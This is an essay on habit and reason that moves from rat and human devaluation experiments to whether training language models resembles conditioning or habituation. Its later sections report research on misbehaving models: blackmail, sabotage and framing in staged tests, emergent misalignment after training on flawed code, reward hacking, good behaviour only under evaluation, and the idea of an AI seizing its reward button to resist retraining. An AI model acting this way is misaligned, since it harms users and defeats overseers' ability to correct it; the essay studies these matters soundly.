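On Amaya's account, a cashier who means to give the full change but still puts the pennies in the tin has made a slip. Her routine was reasonable in a limited sense, because the shop once approved of it, but that does not excuse her. Moving the tin would help more than reminding her that the pennies belong to the customers, which she already knows.

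## What do experiments show about whether habits respond to reasons?

Psychologists test whether an action is habitual by training it with a reward, making the reward worthless, and seeing whether the action continues. This test, called outcome devaluation, does not depend on what people say about why they acted.

The test was a response to the law of effect, which the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed in 1898. According to this law, a situation becomes more likely to produce a response if something satisfying follows the response, and less likely if something unpleasant does. The reward strengthens the link between situation and response, but it is not part of what the animal learns. A rat that has often found food after pressing a lever will press when it sees the lever, but it need not know that pressing brings food. If all learning from reward worked like this, the mechanism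 view would be true of everything we learn that way.

### Making the reward worthless

In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to check what a rat has learned. The experiment has three steps:

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters let the rats eat pellets and then make them ill with an injection of lithium chloride, until they refuse the pellets. Other rats eat the pellets without becoming ill from them.
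3. Both groups go back to the lever, which no longer produces anything.

The lever must deliver no pellets in the third step, because otherwise the rats could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something disgusting. Without pellets, a rat that presses less than the others must be combining two things it already knows, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting.

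In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets, one for each lever press, with rats that had earned 500. The first group pressed less once the pellets had made them ill, so they had learned more than Thorndike's law allows. The second group pressed as much as healthy rats, although they would no longer eat the pellets. Psychologists call the first group's behaviour goal-directed and the second group's a habit.

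To pass the test, a rat needs something like a desire for pellets and a belief that pressing brings them, the pair of states that Davidson called a reason. Dickinson and Cecilia Heyes argued in 1990 that animals do have such beliefs and desires. On that view, a rat presses for a reason at first and, with practice, comes to press without one. This view also comes close to Ryle's idea that each habitual performance is a replica of the one before.

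But practice does not always have this effect. Dickinson argued in 1985 that the effect depends on whether the animal still experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets. A rat that is still learning presses at varying rates and can discover that pressing less brings less food. After long training it presses quickly and steadily, so it no longer finds out what happens when it doesn't press. Later work supports him. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found that rats trained with a choice between two responses remained goal-directed even after extensive training, and Garr and Delamater reported the same in 2019 for rats trained for 60 days to perform a sequence of different responses. Mark Bouton and colleagues found in 2020 that an unexpected kind of food could make a habitual response goal-directed again.

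Dickinson's idea suggests that Ruth's habit at the till would differ from Colin's. Colin was trained to make one response under one threat. Ruth has also kept banknotes that were gifts and run after people who left their wallets behind, so she has experience of when returning something is right and when it isn't.

A rat can also fail the test because it has not learned that the food is worth less to it when it is less hungry. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets when they were not hungry.

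### A stored value and a plan

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan suggested that habits depend on "cached", or stored, values. Each action has a number attached to it, Q, which changes whenever the agent performs the action:

Q becomes Q + a(r − Q)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference r − Q measures how much better or worse the result was than the stored value predicted.

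Suppose a pellet is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.2, and Q, the learned value of pressing the lever, starts at 0. The first rewarded press raises Q to 0.2, the second raises it to 0.36, and after twenty presses it is about 0.99. The experimenters then make the pellets worthless. Q is still 0.99 because the rat has not pressed the lever since, so the rat presses it again when it returns.

A rat that plans would behave differently, because it remembers that pressing the lever brings a pellet and values pressing by what a pellet is worth now. If the pellet is now worth nothing, the value of pressing falls to 0 before the rat touches the lever.

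The stored value falls once the first rat starts pressing for nothing, to 0.79 after one press, then to 0.63 and 0.51. The same thing happens to healthy rats in a test without pellets, so the two groups press alike. If the experimenters turn the pellets back on, only the healthy rats receive something of value. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) reports this pattern. Rats that had learned to avoid the pellets pressed as much as the others when no pellets came, but less once the pellets returned.

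So a habit of this kind responds to changes in value, but only after the agent has repeated the action and experienced the new result. Bermúdez and Felletti argue that it might still be worth having because relying on what has worked before is faster and takes less effort than predicting results, though it adapts less well to new circumstances.

This model may not describe human habits. Several studies have used one task to estimate how much people rely on stored values, and found no relation between that estimate and performance on a separate devaluation test.

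### Attempts to give people habits

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the first evidence that long training produces habits in people as it does in rats. Their 31 participants pressed keys for M&Ms or corn chips when certain patterns appeared on a screen. Some trained for one day and others for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. In the test that followed, those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three kept pressing for it.

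de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five attempts to produce the same effect. The last two repeated Tricomi's procedure as closely as possible, in New York and Amsterdam.

| People | Task | Training compared | How the result lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one electrode |
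| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| 43 | Press a key to win pictures of coins | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost points |
| 64 | Press a key for M&Ms or corn chips | 1 or 3 days | People ate their fill of one snack |
| 51 | Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | 1 or 3 days | People ate their fill of one snack |

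In all five experiments, people responded less for outcomes that had lost their value, and longer training made no reliable difference. In the first, they cut their responses by 74 per cent on the side with the disconnected electrode and by 2 per cent on the other side. In New York, people who trained for three days pressed the keys 8,642 times on average, compared with 1,897 for the others, but were just as sensitive to the loss of value.

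The Amsterdam participants also rated how automatic their pressing had felt. Those with three days' training agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", though the groups did not differ reliably on the scale as a whole. This is slight evidence, but it suggests that an action can become more automatic and still depend on what the person wants. Pollard's definition of habit requires an action to be automatic, whereas the psychologists test whether it has stopped depending on what the person wants.

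Despite these results, people may be able to acquire habits of the rat's kind, since three days of training may be too short. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form an everyday habit, and some took 254. Other short experiments have had similar results. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) found that five times as much training within one session produced no more habit. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a different test, in which responding now prevents the reward, and found no sign of habit after three days' training in three experiments.

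*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* had more success with a phone game that people played in daily life. Those who trained longer were less sensitive to devaluation. But people who were more engaged with the game tended to remain goal-directed, even though they had practised more and won more rewards. People who relied more on stored values were also more goal-directed, which is the opposite of what the cached-value model predicts.

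### Perhaps they still wanted the M&Ms

Eva Pool and colleagues repeated Tricomi's experiment in several laboratories and again found no effect of longer training. Yet when they sorted participants by how much their behaviour had changed, they found that most people in both groups had hardly adjusted. They suggested that one day was enough to give many people a habit, so two more days could add little. Rani Gera and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2023 after repeating the experiment in a brain scanner, as Tricomi had done.

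*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. The participants knew they would not have to eat the snacks they won during the test. Someone who was full could keep pressing because she wanted to eat the M&Ms later or thought the experimenters wanted a high score. She would seem to be acting from blind habit, but she would have a good reason to keep pressing.

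To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with gold bars and diamonds that were worth money. After training 107 students for one or three days, they told them that gold would now reduce their winnings. Longer training again made no difference to how much people cut back on gold. But this time 71 of the 107 clearly adjusted: 40 of the 52 who had trained for three days and 31 of the 55 who had trained for one. If anything, practice seems to have helped people understand what was going on.

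They also reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies. In all three data sets, people who still liked the devalued reward tended to change their pressing least. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so continued liking cannot account for everyone who kept pressing. The researchers also did not include a group that ate snacks, so we do not know how much of the improvement came from the method of devaluation and how much from using money. Their explanation is still more plausible than the idea that people form rigid habits in a single day.

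### When there is no time to think

Robert Hardwick and colleagues found stronger evidence of habit by hurrying people. As Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe the experiment, participants learned which response to make to each of four signals, either in one session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the signals. People who had practised for four days made the old response by mistake more often than those who had practised for one session, but only when they had very little time to prepare.

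*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports a similar result. People with more training were biased towards their old responses when they answered in about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely disappeared at two and a half to three seconds. The researchers had to exclude about half of the participants in one version of the experiment and 30 per cent in another, and they have not yet shown that the task predicts habits outside the laboratory.

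These experiments are good evidence for part of the mechanism view, namely that practice can prepare a response before the person has taken account of what has changed. They are also evidence that the same person can hold the response back if she has a moment to do so, which is what Pollard means by intervention control. A British driver in Calais who meets an oncoming lorry may not have that moment. If we hold him responsible, it is partly because he could have reminded himself, when he left the ferry, to keep right.

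The results fit two views equally well: Moors's view and the default-interventionist picture, in which habit acts first and reason then corrects it. If both processes start together and the practised one is faster, it will determine the response whenever people have to hurry, and the slower one will usually do so when they don't.

De Wit and colleagues point out that a person who keeps responding for something worthless may have a strong habit or weak control over it. Earlier studies found that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept avoiding a shock after the experimenters disconnected the electrode. De Wit and colleagues think that healthy people may form equally strong associations but override them. This supports Pollard's distinction between habit and compulsion, since the difference would lie in how well the person can control the response, not in how strongly she has learned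 it.

### Do habits have goals?

Wendy Wood and colleagues defend the usual view that cues can trigger a habit whatever the person currently wants. Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska argued in 2020 that goals drive habitual behaviour, as they do any other behaviour. On their view, such behaviour changes when people value the goal less or no longer expect the behaviour to achieve it.

A good example for Wood's side comes from a study outside the laboratory that she published with David Neal and others in 2011. People who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate as much of it there when it was stale as when it was fresh. They ate less stale popcorn than fresh when they watched something in a meeting room or had to eat with the hand they did not normally use.

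Kruglanski and Szumowska could say that eating popcorn at the cinema serves other goals, such as having a proper evening out. That might explain why people didn't finish stale popcorn in a meeting room, but not why using the other hand made a difference, since popcorn is as much a part of an evening out whichever hand a person uses. The natural explanation is that the awkwardness made people notice what they were eating.

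Defenders of the goal-driven view can nearly always suggest another goal after the event, a problem similar to the one Kalis and Ometto raised about hidden beliefs and intentions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues avoid this problem by asking people how much they still liked the reward and using the answers to explain their behaviour. On present evidence, Wood is probably right about well-practised behaviour that people carry out without paying attention, such as eating in the dark. But many of the laboratory "habits" that seemed to support her view may have been attempts to get something the experimenters had not thought of.

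### Testing Ruth and Colin

Imagine a psychologist who studies the two shop assistants and assumes that both return surplus notes to please the manager. He gets the manager to switch off the camera and announce that he will no longer check the tills. Colin starts keeping the notes, but Ruth goes on returning them. The psychologist concludes that Colin's behaviour was goal-directed and Ruth's is a blind habit.

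He has made the mistake that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues warn against by removing the value of something Ruth was not trying to get. He would have learned more by changing whose money it was, as when a customer says that the extra note is for the charity.

Even if she pushed that note back, it would show only that her response did not adjust to one change on one occasion. If it happened on Christmas Eve, with a long queue, the time-pressure experiments suggest that she might well push the note back and realise a few seconds later what the customer had said. Her mistake would not show that she could not have stopped herself with a little more time. It would also be no evidence that she had formed the habit without reasons, since the test measures only what she does now. A person who had thought carefully for months about how to treat customers might make the same mistake as someone drilled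 by a manager.

The psychologists' test is also a poor test of honesty, because people can pass it for the wrong reasons. Colin passes when the manager switches off the camera, and so does a rat that has earned only 100 pellets, because both stop when the action no longer gets them what they want. An honest person should respond to some changes and not to others. If Ruth is in a bad mood and does not care that morning whether the customer is pleased, the result of returning the note has lost much of its value to her, but she should still return it because the money is his.

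## Does a training update to a language model work like conditioning or like habituation?

The stored-value rule that psychologists use to explain a rat's habits is closely related to a rule used in training language models. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token and picking one. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine these probabilities. A training update changes the weights slightly to make some outputs more likely. A long series of updates might resemble the way Ruth became honest, or the way a dog comes to salivate at a bell.

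### Training on examples and training by reward

Developers first train a model to predict a vast amount of human writing. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives such a model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and the start date of 2009.

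Further training turns the model into an assistant. In one method, people supply example questions with good answers, and each update makes the tokens of a good answer more likely to follow the text before them. In the other, the model writes an answer and receives a score, called a reward, for the whole answer. The reward may come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, or from a check, such as whether a sum is right. Training by reward can also make bad answers less likely, whereas the examples contain only good ones.

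The basic rule for training by reward goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*:

change in weights = step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the output

The gradient measures how much a small increase in each weight would raise the log probability of the answer the model just produced. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient makes that answer more likely. The baseline is a typical reward, such as the average so far, so an answer becomes more likely only if its reward is higher than usual. The step size sets how far the weights move.

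Suppose a shop has charged a customer twice, and she asks its chat assistant why her bill is so high. For simplicity, the assistant has only two possible answers. One admits the mistake and offers a refund, and the other blames rising prices. As in University of Edinburgh lecture slides, each answer has a number, and the answer with the higher number is more probable. If both numbers are 0, each answer has a probability of 0.50.

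1. The model gives the honest answer and receives a reward of 1. The baseline is 0.5, so reward minus baseline is 0.5.
2. The gradient is 0.5 for the honest answer's number and −0.5 for the other's.
3. With a step size of 1, the honest answer's number rises by 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the other falls by 0.25.
4. The probability of the honest answer is now e^0.25 / (e^0.25 + e^−0.25), or about 0.62.

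A second reward with the same baseline would raise the probability of the honest answer to about 0.71. If the model had blamed rising prices and received a reward of 0, the probabilities would have changed in exactly the same way, because making one of two answers less likely makes the other more likely. Once the model nearly always gives the honest answer, the average reward is close to 1 and further rewards change the probabilities very little.

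Training on examples uses the same gradient without the reward. Here a single example of the honest answer, with the same step size, would raise its probability from 0.50 to 0.73. The main difference is that a model trained on examples learns from answers somebody else wrote, while a model trained by reward learns from answers it wrote itself.

### The case for conditioning

The reward rule closely resembles Thorndike's law of effect. It has no term for what the learner understands, and conditioning is learning in which the learner's understanding makes no difference.

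The reward depends only on the output. Suppose the model admits the double charge on one occasion because of computations that pick out what the shop owes the customer. On another, it gives the same answer because the question is worded like a test, and honest answers do well in tests. Both answers receive a reward of 1. Similarly, a manager can't distinguish Ruth from Colin by counting returned banknotes.

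Lambert explains that several common methods give the same credit to every token of a response, including the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If the model writes that the customer is bound to notice the mistake, so the shop had better own up, a good score for the refund makes that reasoning more likely too. The developers could score the reasoning as well as the answer, but they would then be rewarding the reasons that the model writes down, which may not be what produced the answer, just as Colin could give the old man the right reason for returning his wallet while thinking of the camera.

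### The case for habituation

In the example with two answers, each number belongs to one answer to one question, so the update could not affect anything else. A real model uses the same weights for every answer, so making it more likely to admit one double charge may also change what it writes about a faulty kettle or a late delivery. Which other answers change, and how, depends on how the network computes them. The reward does not depend on how the model arrived at its answer, but the gradient does, because it runs through all the computations that produced the answer.

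*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) describes someone who goes out for pizza with friends and enjoys it. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led her there, such as that it would be fun to see her friends or that the shop is nearby. She does not come to pursue reward for its own sake unless she was already thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. Turner concludes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves" into a learner and need not become its goal.

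If he is right, rewarding the honest answer strengthens whatever produced it, including a concern for what the customer is owed, if the model has anything like one. But in November 2022 Turner withdrew his claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, calling it "not true in general". The update changes the weights in whatever way would make the answer more likely, which might strengthen computations that had little to do with producing it. He still thinks that updates build most easily on what a network already does. For example, someone who already runs away from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run away from all large furry animals.

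Before anyone rewards a language model for admitting a mistake, it has trained on many passages in which people explain why they returned money or condemn someone who kept it. The reward can therefore build on concepts that a rat at a lever lacks. There is some evidence that such concepts affect what models do. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes work by Sofroniew and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found internal representations of emotion concepts, and altering these changed the model's rates of flattery and blackmail. Zare allows that a model may have these representations only because it needs them to predict what people write.

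Training also changes more than one fixed response. The assistant can admit a mistake in words it has never used before, to a customer with a new problem, so its behaviour is unlike the drilled movements that Ryle contrasted with intelligent action. Lambert adds that training on human preferences generalises far better across subjects than training on examples.

But generalisation alone does not rule out conditioning. A dog trained with one bell will also salivate at other bells, and Colin returns wallets as well as banknotes as long as he is on camera. The difference lies in which new cases the learner treats as similar to the old ones. Ruth treats a wallet like a banknote because both belong to somebody else, whereas Colin does so because the manager could see him take either.

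### What the signal tracks

Zare draws the distinction in the same place. Zare argues that training by reward changes a model's weights, internal representations and dispositions, so it can't be distinguished from habituation by saying that habituation reshapes a person from within while training only adjusts a model's outputs. According to Zare, what matters is "what the learning signal tracks and how the resulting dispositions generalize". Training for evaluators' approval can create good habits, but it can also reward flattery, or good behaviour that appears only under evaluation.

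The first half of this criterion, what the signal tracks, doesn't settle which disposition a learner acquires. If the manager docked Colin's pay exactly when a customer lost money, the signal would track fairness perfectly, but Colin might still learn only to protect his wages. Owens also allows that fear of punishment can lead people to become truthful, so a poor signal may not prevent a good disposition. What the signal tracks is evidence about what a learner is likely to acquire, but only the way the disposition generalises shows what the learner did acquire.

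Zare proposes to look for that inside the model as well as in its behaviour. Researchers would temporarily disturb a model's internal state, then see whether the model returned to responding well without the original prompt or reward. They would compare it with a second model that behaved just as well under evaluation but had learned to respond to signs of being evaluated. If both recovered in the same way, the test would not distinguish them. Zare points out that recovery alone would prove nothing about virtue, because a bad disposition can be just as stable as a good one.

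On Zare's account, passing would not be enough to give a model character. The system would also need internal states that its continued working depended on, a history that changed how it evaluated things, and a lasting model of itself. Zare argues that current language models lack these. An agent can ignore a written instruction to treat its battery as low, but it cannot ignore a battery that is running out. Zare acknowledges that the need for these conditions has been argued for but not demonstrated.

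### Ethics as a stable disposition

In the workshop paper *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. They object to the two usual ways of making such systems ethical. They argue that fixed rules break down in unforeseen situations and don't give the system lasting habits. A single reward, they argue, combines safety, fairness and everything else into one number, which hides conflicts between them and encourages the system to score well without behaving well. They want developers to aim instead at "relatively stable habits that hold up when incentives, partners, or contexts change", and would test for these by reversing the incentives or changing who the system deals with.

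Colin would fail that test as soon as the manager switched off the camera. But stability is only part of what we want from an honest person. Ruth should change what she does when the extra note is a gift, even though an assistant who kept pushing it back would be more stable.

Ghasemi and Crowley recommend a method that other researchers had used to train a system in a simple role-playing setting based on the video game *Papers, Please*. Those researchers specified in advance how often a virtuous agent would take the honest action, and subtracted a penalty from the system's reward when it departed from that pattern. The larger the penalty, the closer its behaviour came to the pattern. This resembles a manager who keeps a hand on Ruth's elbow. It makes honest acts reliable whatever the incentives, but it doesn't help the system recognise when an act is honest. Ghasemi and Crowley call the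 setting highly simplified, and they suggest combining the method with learning from the conduct of others, who need not be perfect examples.

They also wonder whether every method of this kind reduces ethics to a single number. The penalty method does, since it subtracts one quantity from another and maximises the result. Having a single number at the end may not in itself rule out the method, because a reward of 1 for returning the note doesn't prevent Ruth from learning that the money is the customer's. But the reward doesn't teach her that, so she has to learn it some other way.

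### What carries over from Aristotle

*The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold 2018) applies to machines Aristotle's remark that nature adapts us to receive the virtues. Engineers would first build a system that can form dispositions, then put it in surroundings where it could learn good ones. A language model, unlike Aristotle's stone, has this capacity. But the capacity may not favour virtue, because rewarding the other answer in the example would have raised the probability of misleading the customer to 0.62 just as easily. Curzer raised the same doubt about people. Human writing may tilt a model towards honesty, since people praise honesty more than fraud, but that would correspond to its upbringing rather than its nature.

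Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, grant for the sake of argument that machine learning could capture habitual good conduct, because habitual responses are regular, but they doubt that it could capture practical wisdom. Such a system would have the morality of a nice teenager, who means well but can't tell when a rule should give way, for example when honesty conflicts with kindness. They think no set of rules or training examples could supply that judgement. Their concession depends on treating habit as the moral equivalent of "muscle memory". If Burnyeat or Vigani is right about habituation, people acquire good habits partly by learning what a situation calls for, so a system without any judgement would not have the habits either. It is also unclear why judgement couldn't come from examples, since Aristotle thought experience gives older people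 an eye for what to do.

Aristotle's account of pleasure and pain applies only in part to language models. For him they are a means of training, and reward does the same job to the extent that it makes some behaviour more likely and some less. They are also a sign of character, because the temperate person is glad to abstain while the continent person has to struggle. The reward in the update rule is just a number, and the rule doesn't require the model to enjoy anything. Turner suggests replacing the misleading word "reward" with "cognition-updater". If a model had competing tendencies, researchers might find traces of a struggle inside it, which would be some analogue of continence. It is harder to find an analogue for shame, which Zare argues needs a self with a past and a standing to lose.

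The update rule also does not ensure that a learner chooses the act for its own sake, which Aristotle counts among the conditions for acting virtuously. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for itself with what they want as a means to something else. Someone scoring the shop assistant's answers may give high marks to apologies because honest answers usually contain one. The model could then learn to apologise whether or not it admits the mistake. If Turner is right that reward mostly builds on what is already there, training can make a model care more about what customers are owed only if some such care was already influencing its answers. This resembles Jimenez's view of practice.

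Aristotle's learner takes part in her own training. Training by reward is partly similar, because the model learns from its own answers, as the lyre-player learns from her own playing. But developers choose the questions, the scores and when to stop. A child whose parent waits for a "thank you" has to work out what she forgot, whereas an update changes the weights whether or not the model produces any reasoning about what it missed. Berberich and Diepold propose letting a machine review its past actions and supply its own praise or blame as reward. That would be closer to Aristotle's adult, who knows which errors she is prone to and pushes herself the other way, though a machine with poor standards would train itself to meet them.

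A capable model might also take part in its training in ways its developers did not intend. Turner's essay quotes a remark by Quintin Pope that an AI might want control of the button that delivers its rewards, so that nobody could change its values in ways it would reject. Ruth would be right to resist a manager who tried to train her out of returning money, but we can say so because she has shown for twenty years what her habit responds to. Developers who do not yet know this about a model have good reason to keep control of the button.

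## Do language models generalise differently when training includes reasons?

Suppose researchers train two copies of a language model on the same answers but give each copy a different reason for them. If training were simple conditioning, the copies would still behave alike in new situations. Several groups ran experiments roughly like this in 2025 and 2026. Most used fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

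### One taste in cheese, two reasons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, came closest to holding the behaviour fixed. They first trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, each on its own set of documents, written by another model, about how its developers wanted it to behave. Both sets contained the same preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by the value of affordability and the other by a liking for American things.

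Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on conversations that expressed the cheese preferences. Afterwards the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly, so practice strengthened the effect of the reasons.

Fine-tuning did more than attach a response to questions about cheese, since it also changed the copies' choices about transport and politics, and in two different ways. But many of the documents mentioned cream cheese and low prices together. A model that had learned only this association would move in the same direction once training made it favour one of the two.

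*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), which unlike Li and colleagues' work was done outside Anthropic, suggests that an association is enough to change how a model generalises, even without reasons. Jose and Stastny trained the larger Llama 3.3 70B on about 19,000 documents describing models that cheat on coding tests as consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. They then taught the model to cheat by rewarding it. It gave consequentialist answers to ethical questions significantly more often than it did after either kind of training alone. The documents described what sort of model cheats but gave no reason for cheating.

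### Reasons in the examples

Anthropic's developers have also put reasons into the training examples themselves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in staged situations where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22 per cent of cases on average. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar opportunities reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.

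They then produced new examples with an added instruction, such as to be open and oppose deception, and deleted the instruction before training. In these examples the assistant also resisted the temptation, but it more often discussed the ethics of what it was doing. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of including reasons. The instruction that worked best also told the model to object openly to unjust rules and to leave final decisions to people, so the examples may have shown better conduct as well as more explanation. The researchers had also switched off the model's separate private reasoning, so the reasons were explanations written for the user.

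Their most interesting result came from examples in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of such advice reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. A model that had learned only a response could not have done this, because in training it advised somebody else and in the tests it had to act. The quality of the advice also mattered. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1.

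However, wide generalisation does not always depend on explanations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that OpenAI improved results on dozens of benchmarks by rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. So the reasons in Anthropic's advice may account for only part of its effect, with the rest due to its variety and quality.

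Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution. The models then answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and the gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Colin is in a similar position when he can recite the staff-room notice about customers' money.

These findings come from a developer studying its own models, and no outside group appears to have repeated the comparison between examples with and without ethical reasoning. The nearest independent evidence, from a rival company, is discouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose well, with explanations of why they avoided the alternative. A second copy was trained on documents in which AIs choose badly, and a third on neither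 set. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, the three copies did not differ significantly on average in tests of how they acted as agents.

The two companies ran different experiments. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through training by reward, but this training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's later training had nothing to do with conduct. An Aristotelian would not be surprised if the effect of an explanation faded when the learner never practised what it explained.

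### Faulty code for a good purpose

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned models on coding answers that contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The bad behaviour did not spread when the models were trained on the same answers but the users had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

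This looks like Ruth and Colin in reverse, because the same harmful act, done for two different purposes, led to two different characters. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching purpose mattered because it explained the code without implying malice.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the experiment and found that the training could still cause harm despite its good purpose. GPT-4.1 models trained on flawed code for teaching gave almost no bad answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent of their answers were bad when the same questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code gave almost no bad answers with or without the note. In GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, the rate with the note was only 0.3 per cent. For GPT-4.1, at least, the teaching purpose had become something like a conditioned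 cue for bad answers.

The effect of the purpose may also depend on the model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared the first training step on the same code with and without a teaching purpose, using one smaller model. The step without the purpose pushed the model about 7 per cent harder towards bad answers. But after 375 steps, the models trained with the purpose gave bad answers in 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of cases, and those trained without it in 1.8 to 5.2 per cent.

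A related technique casts doubt on whether the purpose worked because it was good. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added an instruction to every training example and removed it when testing the model. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the spread of bad conduct from training on flawed code. So did a description of the model as one that often writes code with a subtle error, but an almost identical description that left out the error did not help.

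The meaning of the instruction therefore matters, but being evil does not justify writing flawed code. It explains the code only as a cause, as a sleeping pill explains why someone fell asleep. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the code less surprising to the model. An update changes a model little when the model was already likely to produce the answer, so there is less change to spread to its other behaviour. Stating a teaching purpose would work in the same way, since a model that has just been asked for flawed code is likely to write it.

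They supported this suggestion by teaching a small model to write in capitals when an instruction called it Alice and in Spanish when an instruction called it Bob. Instructions that relied on these invented facts limited the spread of a trait only after the model had learned the facts. An arbitrary association could therefore have the same effect as an explanation.

Dubiński and colleagues found stronger evidence that models can treat such instructions as cues. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions with answers that fitted Hitler, such as Wagner for favourite composer, and added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked for their names in the format used in training, the models nearly always answered "Hitler" if the instruction was included and rarely did if it was left out. Many models also answered "Hitler" when told never to adopt unexpected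 characters, although the results varied widely between training runs. Someone who understood the original instruction as the explanation for the training answers would not answer "Hitler" when told the opposite.

In another experiment, the cues had less effect when the model learned from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on obviously false replies to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When another model had written the replies, the same instruction later led to misconduct in 21.6 per cent of answers, and an opposite instruction also led to some. When GPT-4.1 had written the replies itself, the original instruction led to misconduct in 11.6 per cent of answers, and the opposite one no longer did. But training on its own replies did not help every model they tried.

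### Repeating a reason without following it

Jose and Stastny's main experiment concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that models which learn to do this on coding problems also start to misbehave elsewhere, and that permitting the cheating in an instruction during training prevents this wider misbehaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models it tested. Jose and Stastny did find a benefit, since their models that cheated with permission behaved about as well in other respects as models that had never learned to cheat.

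They then removed the instruction and tried to teach the same justification beforehand, by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find and repair weaknesses. By every ordinary test, the model had accepted this. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended its view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had cheated without training on the documents. Averaged over ten measures of misconduct, its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. The documents had worsened one of the ten measures even before the model learned to cheat.

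So the model could state and defend a reason that did not govern what it learned from its own acts. Jose and Stastny suggest that their documents could create a new association, such as the one between cheating and consequentialism, but could not override the old one between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model. They also used far fewer documents than a model's original training includes, so more documents might have worked.

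Researchers have also compared lists of rules with and without reasons, with conflicting results. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of the same five rules. The first stated them briefly, the second added more detailed rules, and the third explained the values behind them. They then measured how often models reinterpreted their own rules in their reasoning to excuse harmful acts. One model did this in 20 per cent of cases with the brief rules, 12 per cent with the added rules and 2 per cent with the explanations. The other did so in 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

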